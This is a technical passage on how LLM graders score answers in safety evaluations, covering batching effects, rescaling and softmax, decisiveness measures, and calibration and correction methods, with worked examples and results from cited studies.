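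In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) asked two models which papers to include in five literature reviews, presenting the papers one at a time or in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6-26.7% of decisions by Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3-14.0% by OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini figures are harder to interpret because adding one sentence about how many papers to expect changed up to 9.3% of that model's batched decisions.

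In the one review where about half of the papers were relevant, batching reduced the share that Llama included by 25 percentage points and the share that GPT-5-mini included by 11. In the four reviews with fewer relevant papers, batching increased the share that Llama included. Hida and colleagues suggest that the models may pull each batch towards an intermediate share of inclusions, which would mean that the grader itself rescales its judgements within each batch. A grader that did this when scoring harm would make safe target models look worse and dangerous ones look better. But the evidence includes only one balanced review, and the experiment could not identify the cause.

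### The cost of grading items separately

Xie and Alanwar recommend putting one ambiguous item in each prompt and using prompt caching, in which the provider stores the processed rubric and charges less to reuse it. If the rubric and instructions have S tokens, each item has L, a batch holds k items, and cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, the input cost per item is

- cS + L for one item per prompt with a cache
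- S/k + L for a batch without a cache
- cS/k + L for a batch with a cache.

With a 2,000-token rubric, 300-token answers, batches of 25 and cached tokens at a tenth of the ordinary price (c = 0.1), the input for each answer costs as much as 500 ordinary tokens with caching alone, 380 with batching alone and 308 with both. With neither, it would cost as much as 2,300. These figures leave out output tokens and the initial cost of storing the rubric in the cache. Caching also requires all the shared text to come before the answer, and some providers cache only prompts above a minimum length.

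Batching saves almost nothing on long transcripts. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens, separate grading with a cache costs 10,200 tokens per transcript and a cached batch costs 10,008, about 2% less.

An evaluator who runs the model herself could instead use an attention mask that prevents each item and its verdict from depending on the other items. Fine-tuning can also reduce the dependence on order, though it does not guarantee separability. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) trained models to score several search results in one prompt, penalising them when a result's score changed with the order. One pass with the trained model gave more consistent sets of results above a threshold than averaging the untrained model's scores over ten orders.

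Anyone who batches answers can measure the effect of batching without human labels. Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting how many decisions differ between batched and single-item grading, and how many differ between two random partitions of the items into batches, alongside the effect of a trivial change such as renaming the labels.

### Batches inside the computer

A score can also change slightly when each answer has its own prompt. Servers process prompts in batches for speed, and the size and make-up of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. The grader does not read the other prompts in the batch, but this difference can still change a close decision.

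In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that some of their grader's scores changed when adding new records altered how their software packed the old ones into computing batches. The grader, Gemma-4-31B, gave the probability that a set of passages contained a complete chain of evidence. Among 8,856 records, 82.7% of the scores stayed exactly the same. The order of the two scores flipped in 17 of the 2,214 pairs of records compared, all with scores less than 0.001 apart. Identical packing reproduced every score exactly. One record's score moved by 0.992 on the 0-1 scale, and Han and colleagues do not attribute shifts that large to rounding.

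In Xie and Alanwar's study, running the same prompts one at a time changed 0.5-2.1% of decisions on harm and short answers, far fewer than putting the items in different prompts. These numerical effects can still make a grader inconsistent at temperature zero. *Instability Floors* (2026) points out that users of a hosted model usually cannot control them, because the computing batch depends on who else is using the service. Some software makes results independent of the computing batch, but it reportedly has lower throughput.

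A repeatability test that uses only one text length can miss numerical differences caused by batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that one small model gave identical results at every batch size tested when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 caused numerical differences at about 54% of the steps tested, while batches of 32 caused none. Evaluators should test repeatability with answers of the lengths they plan to grade.

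### A scored example in the prompt

Some evaluators show the grader another answer with its score as a reference, hoping this will make its scoring more consistent. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions with four answers each. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and they counted a question as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

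Accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from a different category of question worked as well as one from the same category (both 72.4%). When the researchers averaged eight scores per answer, a bad example made little difference to accuracy (81.7%, against 81.5% without an example) but raised the cost from 5.0 to 5.6 times that of a single score without an example.

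These results concern which of four answers wins, so they do not show whether an example makes a score of 7 mean the same thing across questions or graders. Lail and Markham chose a new random example for each question, and GPT-5.4 scored it only once, so any error in that score could affect the scores of all four answers.

To compare scores across prompts, a safety evaluator should give the grader the same scored example every time. Differences between the answers' scores then cannot come from different examples, although the score attached to the example may still shift all the results. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls this shift "reference answer score bias". Grading the same sample of answers twice, with the example marked 5 and then 7, would show how much the choice of score matters.

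## When rescaled scores look more decisive than the grader was

Suppose a grader scores three answers for harm several times each, and their averages are 7, 7.5 and 8 out of 10. The evaluator wants percentages that show how strongly the scores point to each answer as the most harmful. One common calculation gives the third answer 43%, or 92% if she applies min-max rescaling first. The grader's scores are the same in both cases, but a reader who sees only the 92% will probably think the grader was nearly certain.

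Decisiveness is how strongly the reported scores separate the options or favour one verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. It differs from discrimination, which is how well the scores put the answers in the right order. A grader that assigns 1s and 10s at random is very decisive but has an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Another grader might score three answers 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 and always get the order right, despite being much less decisive. Decisiveness also differs from the grader's confidence in its own output, measured for example by the probability it assigns to the score it writes. The 92% came from the evaluator's arithmetic, so it doesn't measure the grader's confidence or the chance that the third answer is the most harmful.

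Decisive scores can still be poor measures of how good a response is. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked graders whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. Most of these scores were close to 0 or 1. They were at least as accurate as ordinary 1-10 scores for identifying the better of two responses, but correlated much less well with ratings from people and GPT-4.

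### Measuring decisiveness

The simplest measure is the gap between the top two options, which is 0.5 points for the three answers. If the evaluator reports percentages, she can use the top option's share instead.

Over many comparisons, she can count ties. Girrbach and colleagues had twelve graders score pairs of responses and compared the results with GPT-4's preferences. Subtracting the share of pairs in the right order from the share that were right or tied gives the share of ties:

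| Grader | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 1-5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3 70B | 1-10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1-5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1-10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Llama and InternLM both gave fewer ties on the longer scale. Llama's share of orderings that agreed with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 points and its share that disagreed rose by 4.3, so most of its extra decisions agreed with GPT-4. For InternLM, the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, no better than breaking the ties at random. For five of the twelve graders, disagreements with GPT-4 rose by more than agreements.

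Unanimity over repeated gradings is another measure. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a flip rate for a grader that compares answers A and B several times:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of repeats)

If ten repeats produce seven verdicts for A, two for B and one tie, the flip rate is 0.3. A flip rate of zero doesn't mean that one answer is much better than the other. The grader may choose A every time because of a trivial advantage, or because A always comes first in the prompt.

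Min-max rescaling and z-scores can change the size of the gap and the favourite's share, but they preserve exact ties and the winner of each repeat. The share of ties and the flip rate are therefore better evidence of how decisive the grader was.

### How the 43% became 92%

The calculation that turned the scores into percentages is called softmax:

share of option i = exp(x_i / τ) / Σ exp(x_j / τ)

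Here x_i is the score of option i, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the evaluator chooses. Language models use the same formula to turn their internal token scores into probabilities, which is why they also have a temperature setting. The shares depend only on the gaps between scores. If one option scores d higher than another, its share is exp(d / τ) times as large.

With a temperature of 0.2, the three answers come out like this:

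| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Mapped by the ends of the scale | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
| Share after mapping | 25% | 32% | 43% |
| Min-max score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share after min-max | 0.6% | 7.5% | 92% |

The top two answers are 0.056 apart after mapping and 0.5 apart after min-max rescaling. After softmax, the top answer's share is 1.3 times the runner-up's with the mapped scores and 12 times with the rescaled scores.

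The temperature matters just as much:

| Temperature | Answer 3's share after mapping | Answer 3's share after min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 70% | over 99.9% |

Min-max rescaling has the same effect as lowering the temperature. The three raw scores cover one ninth of the scale, so stretching them to 0-1 multiplies every gap by nine. An evaluator who kept the mapped scores and divided the temperature by nine, from 0.2 to about 0.022, would also get 92%. But she would be using one temperature for every batch, and could report it. Min-max rescaling in effect sets a different temperature for each batch, and the closer together the scores are, the lower it is. Scores of 1, 5.5 and 10, which span the whole scale, also become 0.6%, 7.5% and 92% after min-max rescaling.

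Dividing by the standard deviation can also make small gaps between scores look large. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a paper on training models with graded rewards, compares rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both sets have z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The paper's own method subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant 6, which gives −3, 0 and 3 for the first set and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second. In a diagnostic run, the model trained this way improved faster and reached a higher peak than the one trained on z-scores. This is only one comparison, and it concerns training, but it suggests that the size of the gaps contained useful information.

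### Min-max and softmax in survey research

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) uses min-max rescaling followed by softmax to turn written survey answers into ratings from 1 to 5. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, measures how similar an answer is to five reference statements, one for each rating. The similarities are usually very close together. For an answer beginning "Maybe. It depends", they ranged from 0.812 to 0.895. After min-max rescaling, the correct statement scored 1.00 and the runner-up 0.31. At a softmax temperature of 0.2, the correct statement's share would be about 1.3 times the runner-up's without rescaling and about 30 times with it.

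Rescaling did not improve the best accuracy in a pilot by Vera Pichardo, which tested thirteen combinations of rescaling and temperature on 17 answers. Min-max rescaling at a temperature of 0.05 and no rescaling at 0.005 tied for first place, with nine exact matches each. A tie is roughly what we would expect, since stretching scores from a range of width 0.1 to one of width 1 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Min-max rescaling gave more stable results across temperatures, which is a practical reason to use it, although 17 answers are too few to show much.

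On a larger set of 69 answers, the method got 45 exactly right at both 0.05 and 0.20 temperature. But for scores like those in the "Maybe" example, that rise in temperature cuts the favourite's share from about a million times the runner-up's to about 30 times.

Vera Pichardo also computes a confidence score from the shares using entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The confidence score is 0 if all options have equal shares and 1 if one option has the entire share. For the three harm scores, it would be 0.02 after mapping and 0.72 after min-max rescaling. In the survey tests, ratings with higher confidence scores were right more often, so the score can help researchers choose which ratings to check first. But it depends on the temperature, and a score of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of such ratings are right.

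### Rescaling can change which item looks least certain

When confidence scores are used only to choose which items a person checks, their order matters but their level may not. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) studies classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into shares that sum to 1. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which label wins, so accuracy stays the same, but it can change how the items rank by confidence.

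Here are two invented items with three possible labels each, at a temperature of 1:

| | Logits | Winner's share | Winner's share after doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item P | 5, 4, 0 | 73% | 88% |
| Item Q | 5, 3.5, 3.5 | 69% | 91% |

Item P has one close rival label, while item Q has two that are further behind. A reviewer with time for only one item would check Q before the logits are doubled and P afterwards. As the logits grow, softmax gives the closest rival more weight relative to the others, until only the gap between the top two labels matters. Liang and colleagues point out that no scale between the extremes is the natural one to use, so a researcher could make a confidence score look better or worse just by choosing the scale.

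One recommended remedy is to rank items by the gap between the top two logits, because multiplying every logit by the same number leaves that order unchanged. This fails under min-max rescaling, which multiplies each batch by a different number. For example, the gap between the top two scores is 1 in a batch of 7, 7 and 8, and 5 in a batch of 1, 5 and 10. After min-max rescaling the gaps are 1 and 0.56, so the batch whose top two scores were closer now appears to have the clearer winner.

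### When stretching is justified

Stretching scores can be justified because graders often use only a small part of the scale. Girrbach and colleagues found that responses marked as preferred in their dataset often scored above 8 out of 10, while Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, two of the steadier graders, gave the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. If a grader puts nearly everything between 7 and 9, half a point may be a large difference for that grader, and mapping scores by the ends of the scale makes real differences look negligible.

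This argument works only if the gaps between scores are larger than the noise in the grading. Stretching the scores multiplies the gaps and the noise by the same factor, so it cannot make a gap more trustworthy. Noise gave the five equally harmful answers scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. At a temperature of 0.2, the top-scoring answer gets 33% after mapping but 80% after min-max rescaling.

A grader's score for the same response can vary considerably between samples. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten scores for each response at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent graders gave their most common score only 70-80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40-50% of the time. When most scores are 7s and 8s, one point of noise can easily reverse the order of two answers.

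It is better to get larger gaps from the measurement itself than from rescaling. Vera Pichardo rewrote the survey reference statements in more concrete and varied language, which widened the typical range of similarities from about 0.05 to 0.09. With the best settings for each set of statements, exact matches in the pilot rose from 53% to 82%. Probability-weighted scores can also help. Girrbach and colleagues found that these were at least as accurate as written 1-10 scores for choosing between two responses. In both cases the larger gaps came from new information about the answers.

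### Checking margins against people

An evaluator can find out how much a gap is worth by checking whether people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, did this for a benchmark in which coding agents turn scientific figures into editable slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide from 0 to 100. The researchers then took 2,990 cases in which a person had preferred one of two slides, and checked how often the preferred slide also had the higher score:

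| Gap between the scores | Agreement, one grading run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The grader agreed with people more often when the gap between its scores was larger. Below two points, it did about as well as a coin toss, and Fan and colleagues treat such gaps as ties. People agreed with each other on only 59% of the 154 pairs that more than one person had judged.

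A cutoff of two points looks too low for a single run. When GPT-5.4 regraded the same slide, its scores typically had a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points. The difference between two slides' scores contains noise from both, so its standard deviation is about √2 times as large, or 4.7 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, two slides that deserve the same score will differ by at least two points about two-thirds of the time, by at least five points 29% of the time and by at least ten points 3% of the time. Fan and colleagues also tried cutoffs of zero and five points, and overall agreement with people, counting ties, stayed between 51% and 53%.

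Fan and colleagues conclude from the three-run results that gaps under two points reflect slides of equal quality. The evidence for this is weaker, because a person had expressed a preference in each of these cases. People may have noticed differences that the grader missed or that its rubric weighted differently. For example, the study found that people cared more about how slides looked, while the rubric also took off points for slides that were hard to edit.

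A cutoff chosen for one grader may not suit another. The researchers had a second grader, Qwen3.6-27B, score all the slides. The two graders ranked the ten combinations of model and software almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.988). But the gap between the best and worst combinations was 16.5 points with GPT-5.4 and 21.8 with Qwen. GPT-5.4 scored two versions of one agent, MiniMax-M3, 0.04 points apart, while Qwen scored them 4.5 points apart.

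A grader can rank outputs much as a person does but score the differences between them as larger. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tested whether language models improve code that a program has reconstructed from compiled software. A grader and a human rater ranked the versions similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77, but the grader's gap between the raw and improved code was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, and the paper leaves open which of the two was closer to the truth.

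### Regrade, then compare the gap with the spread

Evaluators without human preferences can at least check whether a gap is larger than the grader's own noise:

1. Grade each answer several times with the same prompt, and keep the raw scores.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each answer's scores.
3. Divide the gap between two means by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²) / k), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations (dividing by k − 1 to compute them) and k is the number of gradings per answer.

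As a rough guide, noise could easily explain the gap if the result is below 2. With only a few gradings, the standard deviations are uncertain, so the evaluator should use a threshold higher than 2.

Suppose the three answers got these scores in four gradings:

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Answer 2 | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7.5 | 0.58 |
| Answer 3 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.82 |

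The gap between answers 2 and 3 is 0.5, which is equal to its standard error. These scores do not justify calling answer 3 the most harmful, let alone giving it 92%. If the spread stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 16 gradings of each answer for the gap to reach two standard errors. If the grader's scores had varied by only a tenth of a point, four gradings would have been plenty, and the evaluator could reasonably have stretched the scores to make the difference visible.

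Rescaling the means and standard deviations with the same constants does not change the ratio of the gap to its standard error. After rescaling by the ends of the scale, the gap and its standard error are both 0.056, so the ratio is still 1. Rescaling each run separately would change the ratio, because each run would be rescaled by its own minimum and maximum.

The test works only if repeated runs can give different scores. A grader at temperature zero may give the same score every time, which makes the standard error zero and any gap look certain. The evaluator can raise the temperature or make small changes to the prompt, such as rewording an instruction. If she grades several answers in one prompt, she should also regroup them between runs, because the grader can give a confident verdict on an answer in one batch and the opposite verdict in the next.

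## Calibration of grader scores

Grading an answer repeatedly shows how noisy its score is, but it takes reference labels to find out what the score means.

### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for two kinds of agreement. A grader's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being harmful are harmful. Its scores on a rubric's scale are calibrated if they match the scores people would give, so that people would give roughly a 7 to the answers it scores as 7.

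Evaluators can derive accurate probabilities from a grader's scores even when the scores themselves are wrong. Suppose a grader usually scores answers two points lower than people do. If people consider 90% of the answers it scores 6 harmful, the evaluator can report a 90% probability that an answer with that score is harmful.

Mapping a score to the 0-1 range does not make it a probability. The poisoner story's score of 7 maps to 0.67, but people might consider 20% or 95% of the answers with that score harmful.

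### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far probabilities are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability given to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the three-answer example, the same grader scores gave the favourite a share of 43% or 92%, depending on the rescaling. Suppose a reader treats these shares as probabilities, and people find that the favourite is the most harmful answer in 43% of such cases. A claim of 43% then has a Brier score of 0.43 × 0.57² + 0.57 × 0.43² = 0.245, while a claim of 92% has a score of 0.43 × 0.08² + 0.57 × 0.92² = 0.485. The difference is 0.24, which equals (0.92 − 0.43)². The 92% claim is also much worse than saying 50% every time, which has a score of 0.25.

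The 43% estimate could be wrong, since it came from an arbitrary temperature of 0.2. If the favourite were the most harmful answer in 70% of cases, miscalibration would add 0.07 to the Brier score of the 43% estimate and only 0.05 to that of the 92% estimate. The evaluator needs labels to know how often the favourite is the most harmful answer.

Grouping the forecasts by their value splits the Brier score into three parts:

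Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

For group k, w_k is the group's share of all items, p_k is the stated probability and o_k is the observed frequency. The overall frequency is o.

- Reliability, the first part, is the gap between probabilities and frequencies. Despite the name, it measures miscalibration and not whether scores repeat.
- Resolution, the second part, measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency. It lowers the Brier score, because a useful grader separates harmful answers from harmless ones.
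- Uncertainty, the third part, depends only on how common harm is.

Suppose a grader gives 50 answers a 90% chance of being harmful and another 50 a 10% chance. People find 35 harmful answers in the first group (70%) and five in the second (10%). The reliability term is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, resolution is 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17. Replacing the 90% with 70% would remove the miscalibration and lower the score to 0.15. A grader that gave all 100 answers a 40% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.24.

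### Expected calibration error

Many papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. Items are grouped into bins by their stated probability, and ECE is the average absolute gap between each bin's mean stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of items in the bin. In the example above, ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

ECE has no resolution term, so the grader that always outputs 40% would get a perfect score of 0. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab (2026) rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They also note that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. ECE and the Brier score can also rank methods differently. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compared two ways of turning scores for search results into probabilities. On one set of queries, simple logistic regression had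 the lower ECE (0.007 against 0.017), but the other method had the lower Brier score on 97.8% of the queries.

For safety, the bigger problem is that ECE does not distinguish missed harm from false alarms. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had language models decide whether to flag items from seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. ECE here compares a model's confidence in its own verdict with how often the verdict was right:

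| Model | ECE | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 85% | 8% |

OLMo had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but missed more than half of the harmful items. Reporting ECE separately for harmful and benign items is more informative. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones, which it usually flagged as harmful with high confidence.

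A grader with a very low ECE can still make dangerous mistakes. The safety grader in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) had an ECE of 0.014 on a set of labelled responses, yet it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones. Adding Llama-Guard-3, a model trained to flag harmful content, as a second grader would have caught only 15 of these 30. If the two graders' errors were independent, both would have missed only about three.

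### Why a correction needs raw scores

An evaluator with labelled examples can fit a correction curve that replaces each score with the probability or human rating that the labels suggest. But a single curve maps equal scores to the same value, so it can't correct for rescaling that the evaluator has already done within each batch.

In the running example, a min-max score of 1.0 stands for a raw 3 in batch 1 and a raw 10 in batch 2. Suppose people consider 5% of the answers with a raw 3 harmful and 95% of those with a raw 10. If the labelled sample has equal numbers of each, the best single probability of harm for a rescaled 1.0 is 50%. This probability is calibrated in the sample, since half of the answers at 1.0 are harmful, but it's 45 percentage points too high for the 3s and 45 too low for the 10s. The Brier score for these answers is 0.25, compared with 0.05 for a curve fitted to the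 raw scores. If the next evaluation has mostly batches like batch 1, the 50% will be badly calibrated there.

The evaluator should fit the correction curve to raw scores, because min-max normalisation within each batch can give the same raw score different values in different batches. More labels would not fix this, and z-scores and ranks computed within a batch have the same problem. She could let the curve depend on each batch's minimum and maximum, but with those two numbers she could recover the raw scores. Rescaling scores by the ends of the rubric's scale before fitting does no harm, because it uses the same constants for every batch.

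### Five correction methods

The usual methods all learn from answers that people have scored. Here are the results of four of them for five invented answers (Platt scaling is missing because it produces probabilities):

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Human score | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Constant offset | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Linear fit | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
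| Isotonic regression | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Quantile matching | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

A constant offset adds the average difference between the human and grader scores, here 6 − 4.6 = 1.4, to every grader score. This method needs the fewest labels. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, 25 labels give the offset a standard error of 0.4, and 100 labels reduce that to 0.2. The method fails when the grader is more severe in some parts of the scale than in others.

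A linear fit also estimates a slope, so it can correct for a grader that uses too little of the scale. Least squares gives 0.96 + 1.10x for the five answers. Like anchor items, the labelled answers have to cover the whole scale.

When a least-squares line is used to predict human scores from a grader's scores, its slope equals their correlation times the ratio of the human spread to the grader's spread, so a weak correlation pulls every score towards the average. Suppose the grader and people both average 4 with the same spread, and their scores correlate at 0.5. A raw 9 becomes 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. This is the best linear guess at the human score, but an evaluator who applies a threshold of 7 to these guesses will report too little harm. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) includes an alternative that matches the mean and standard deviation of the grader's scores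 to those of human scores on anchor items. In this example, it leaves the 9 unchanged and keeps the spread realistic, but makes larger errors on individual answers.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to yes/no labels:

P(harmful) = σ(ax + b)

With a = 1 and b = −7, a score of 5 becomes 12%, a 7 becomes 50% and a 9 becomes 88%. If the grader already gives probabilities, x is the log-odds. Temperature scaling is simpler and only divides the log-odds by a constant, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 92% into 77%. In Hu's study, using one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The scaling didn't change any verdicts, so OLMo would still miss 54% of the harmful items.

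Platt scaling needs enough labelled examples of both harmful and harmless answers. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain only about two harmful ones. Platt scaling also fails if the true relationship between score and probability of harm isn't S-shaped, or if too many scores are identical. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a safety model that reasoned before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no intermediate scores to adjust.

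Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. The algorithm sorts the answers by grader score. Wherever the average human score drops from one grader score to the next, it merges the two groups and assigns both their combined average, repeating this until no drops remain. People gave answer C an 8 and answer D a 6, although the grader scored D higher, so both get 7. Because the curve is more flexible than a straight line, it needs more labels, and it fits their noise where they are sparse.

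*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel evaluations to fit a separate isotonic curve for each of three graders on each of four scores, including patient safety. This removed the average gap between graders and experts. But the graders had been too strict, so calibration raised their scores, and because the scale stopped at 5, the scores were compressed into a narrower range. The graders also agreed better with each other afterwards, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the curves had pulled all three towards the same expert scores.

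Quantile matching sorts the grader's scores and the human scores separately, then replaces each grader score with the human score at the same position. It ignores which human score belongs to which answer, so C becomes 6 and D becomes 8, the reverse of their human scores. At a threshold of 7, the matched scores give the same harmful rate as the human scores, two in five, but flag D instead of C. The method needs enough human scores to show how common each level is, including the rare high ones. Its worst failure, which is easy to overlook, is that even a grader that scored at random would end up with the same score distribution as people.

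None of these methods can place C above D, because none reverses the grader's order. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged. An evaluator who only needs an overall rate can correct it directly, without changing individual scores.

An evaluator should test any calibration method on labels that she did not use to fit it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) points out that isotonic regression always reproduces the average of its own training labels, so checking it on those labels would show no average error even for a poor grader. Cross-fitting avoids this by fitting the curve on, say, four-fifths of the labels, testing it on the rest, and rotating until every label has been used for testing.

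### How the methods compare

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared quantile matching with more than a dozen other corrections. Four graders scored answers from five datasets on five-point scales, and the researchers held back 30% of the data for testing. These are median results, with the raw figures worked back from the reported improvements:

| | Average error, in points | Distance from the human distribution | Exact matches |
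|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear fit | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling (adapted to five-point scores) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

All four corrections reduced the average error by at least a fifth, but isotonic regression and Platt scaling moved the overall distribution of scores further from the human one. Pulling uncertain scores towards the middle, as the linear fit did when it turned a 9 into a 6.5, would have this effect. The median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the corrected scores were closer to the human level but ranked the answers no better.

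The small differences in average error are only weak grounds for choosing quantile matching. Subasic and colleagues adapted that method themselves and refitted it after every new label, but fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling only once each. Their plots use each method's best result along the way, so quantile matching had more chances to do well. However, they report that it was still ahead of isotonic regression when both had seen all the labels. None of the datasets concerned safety.

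The paper's results help in deciding how many labels to collect. Methods that learned from labels as they arrived typically had an error 5-6% above the best result when stopped after 200 labels, and about 9% above it when stopped after 100. Every method was much less accurate on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric, than elsewhere. A safety evaluator should probably fit a separate curve for each rubric, instead of one curve for chemical information, privacy and sabotage together.

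Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used isotonic regression to correct the scores of ten graders, fitting a separate curve for each grader on each dataset. They then formed a panel for each item from the graders predicted to be most reliable. With corrected scores, the panel's Kendall correlation with human scores rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for whether answers stuck to their sources, but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for whether summaries were complete. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

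The effects on single graders were larger. On one set of summaries, the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after the curve lowered many of its 5s to 4. An isotonic curve can't reverse the order of two answers, but it can give both the same score and so erase a correct difference between them. Isotonic regression mapped all of Llama 3.2's scores for sticking to sources to a single value, as it does when higher grader scores don't go with higher human scores.

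### Safety scores far from human judgement

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations. Two of the metrics concern safety. One is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent took only after the customer confirmed them. The other compares the confirmations the agent requested with those it should have requested.

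| | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: irreversible actions confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: required confirmations requested | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Retail: irreversible actions confirmed | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: required confirmations requested | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

In the telecom conversations, these gaps were the largest on any metric apart from a count of turns. The human scores in this comparison come from one annotator, but the other two also gave telecom agents scores of at least 0.77 on both metrics. In the retail conversations, the gaps were much smaller, and GPT-4.1 was further from people on several other metrics. The paper defines higher scores as safer behaviour, so the people judged the agents to be safer than the graders did, although Singh and colleagues describe the people as stricter about safety.

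Singh and colleagues suggest correcting each metric separately, with a multiplier or a linear function. In their data, a multiplier calculated from one test configuration can fail on another. The human score for irreversible telecom actions was 5.5 times GPT-4.1's score in one of the three configurations and 4.0 times in another. Applying the first multiplier to the second configuration would mean that customers had confirmed 136% of the irreversible actions.

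A line might do better, but the study can't show whether it would, because its correlations compare averages across ten different metrics, not the scores of individual conversations on one metric. The disagreement also seems to come partly from the rubric. When an agent passed a risky request to a person, the graders sometimes credited it for caution and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. A correction curve can't separate the scores produced by these two readings, so the evaluator first has to specify in the rubric which one applies.

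### Labels that pick the wrong correction

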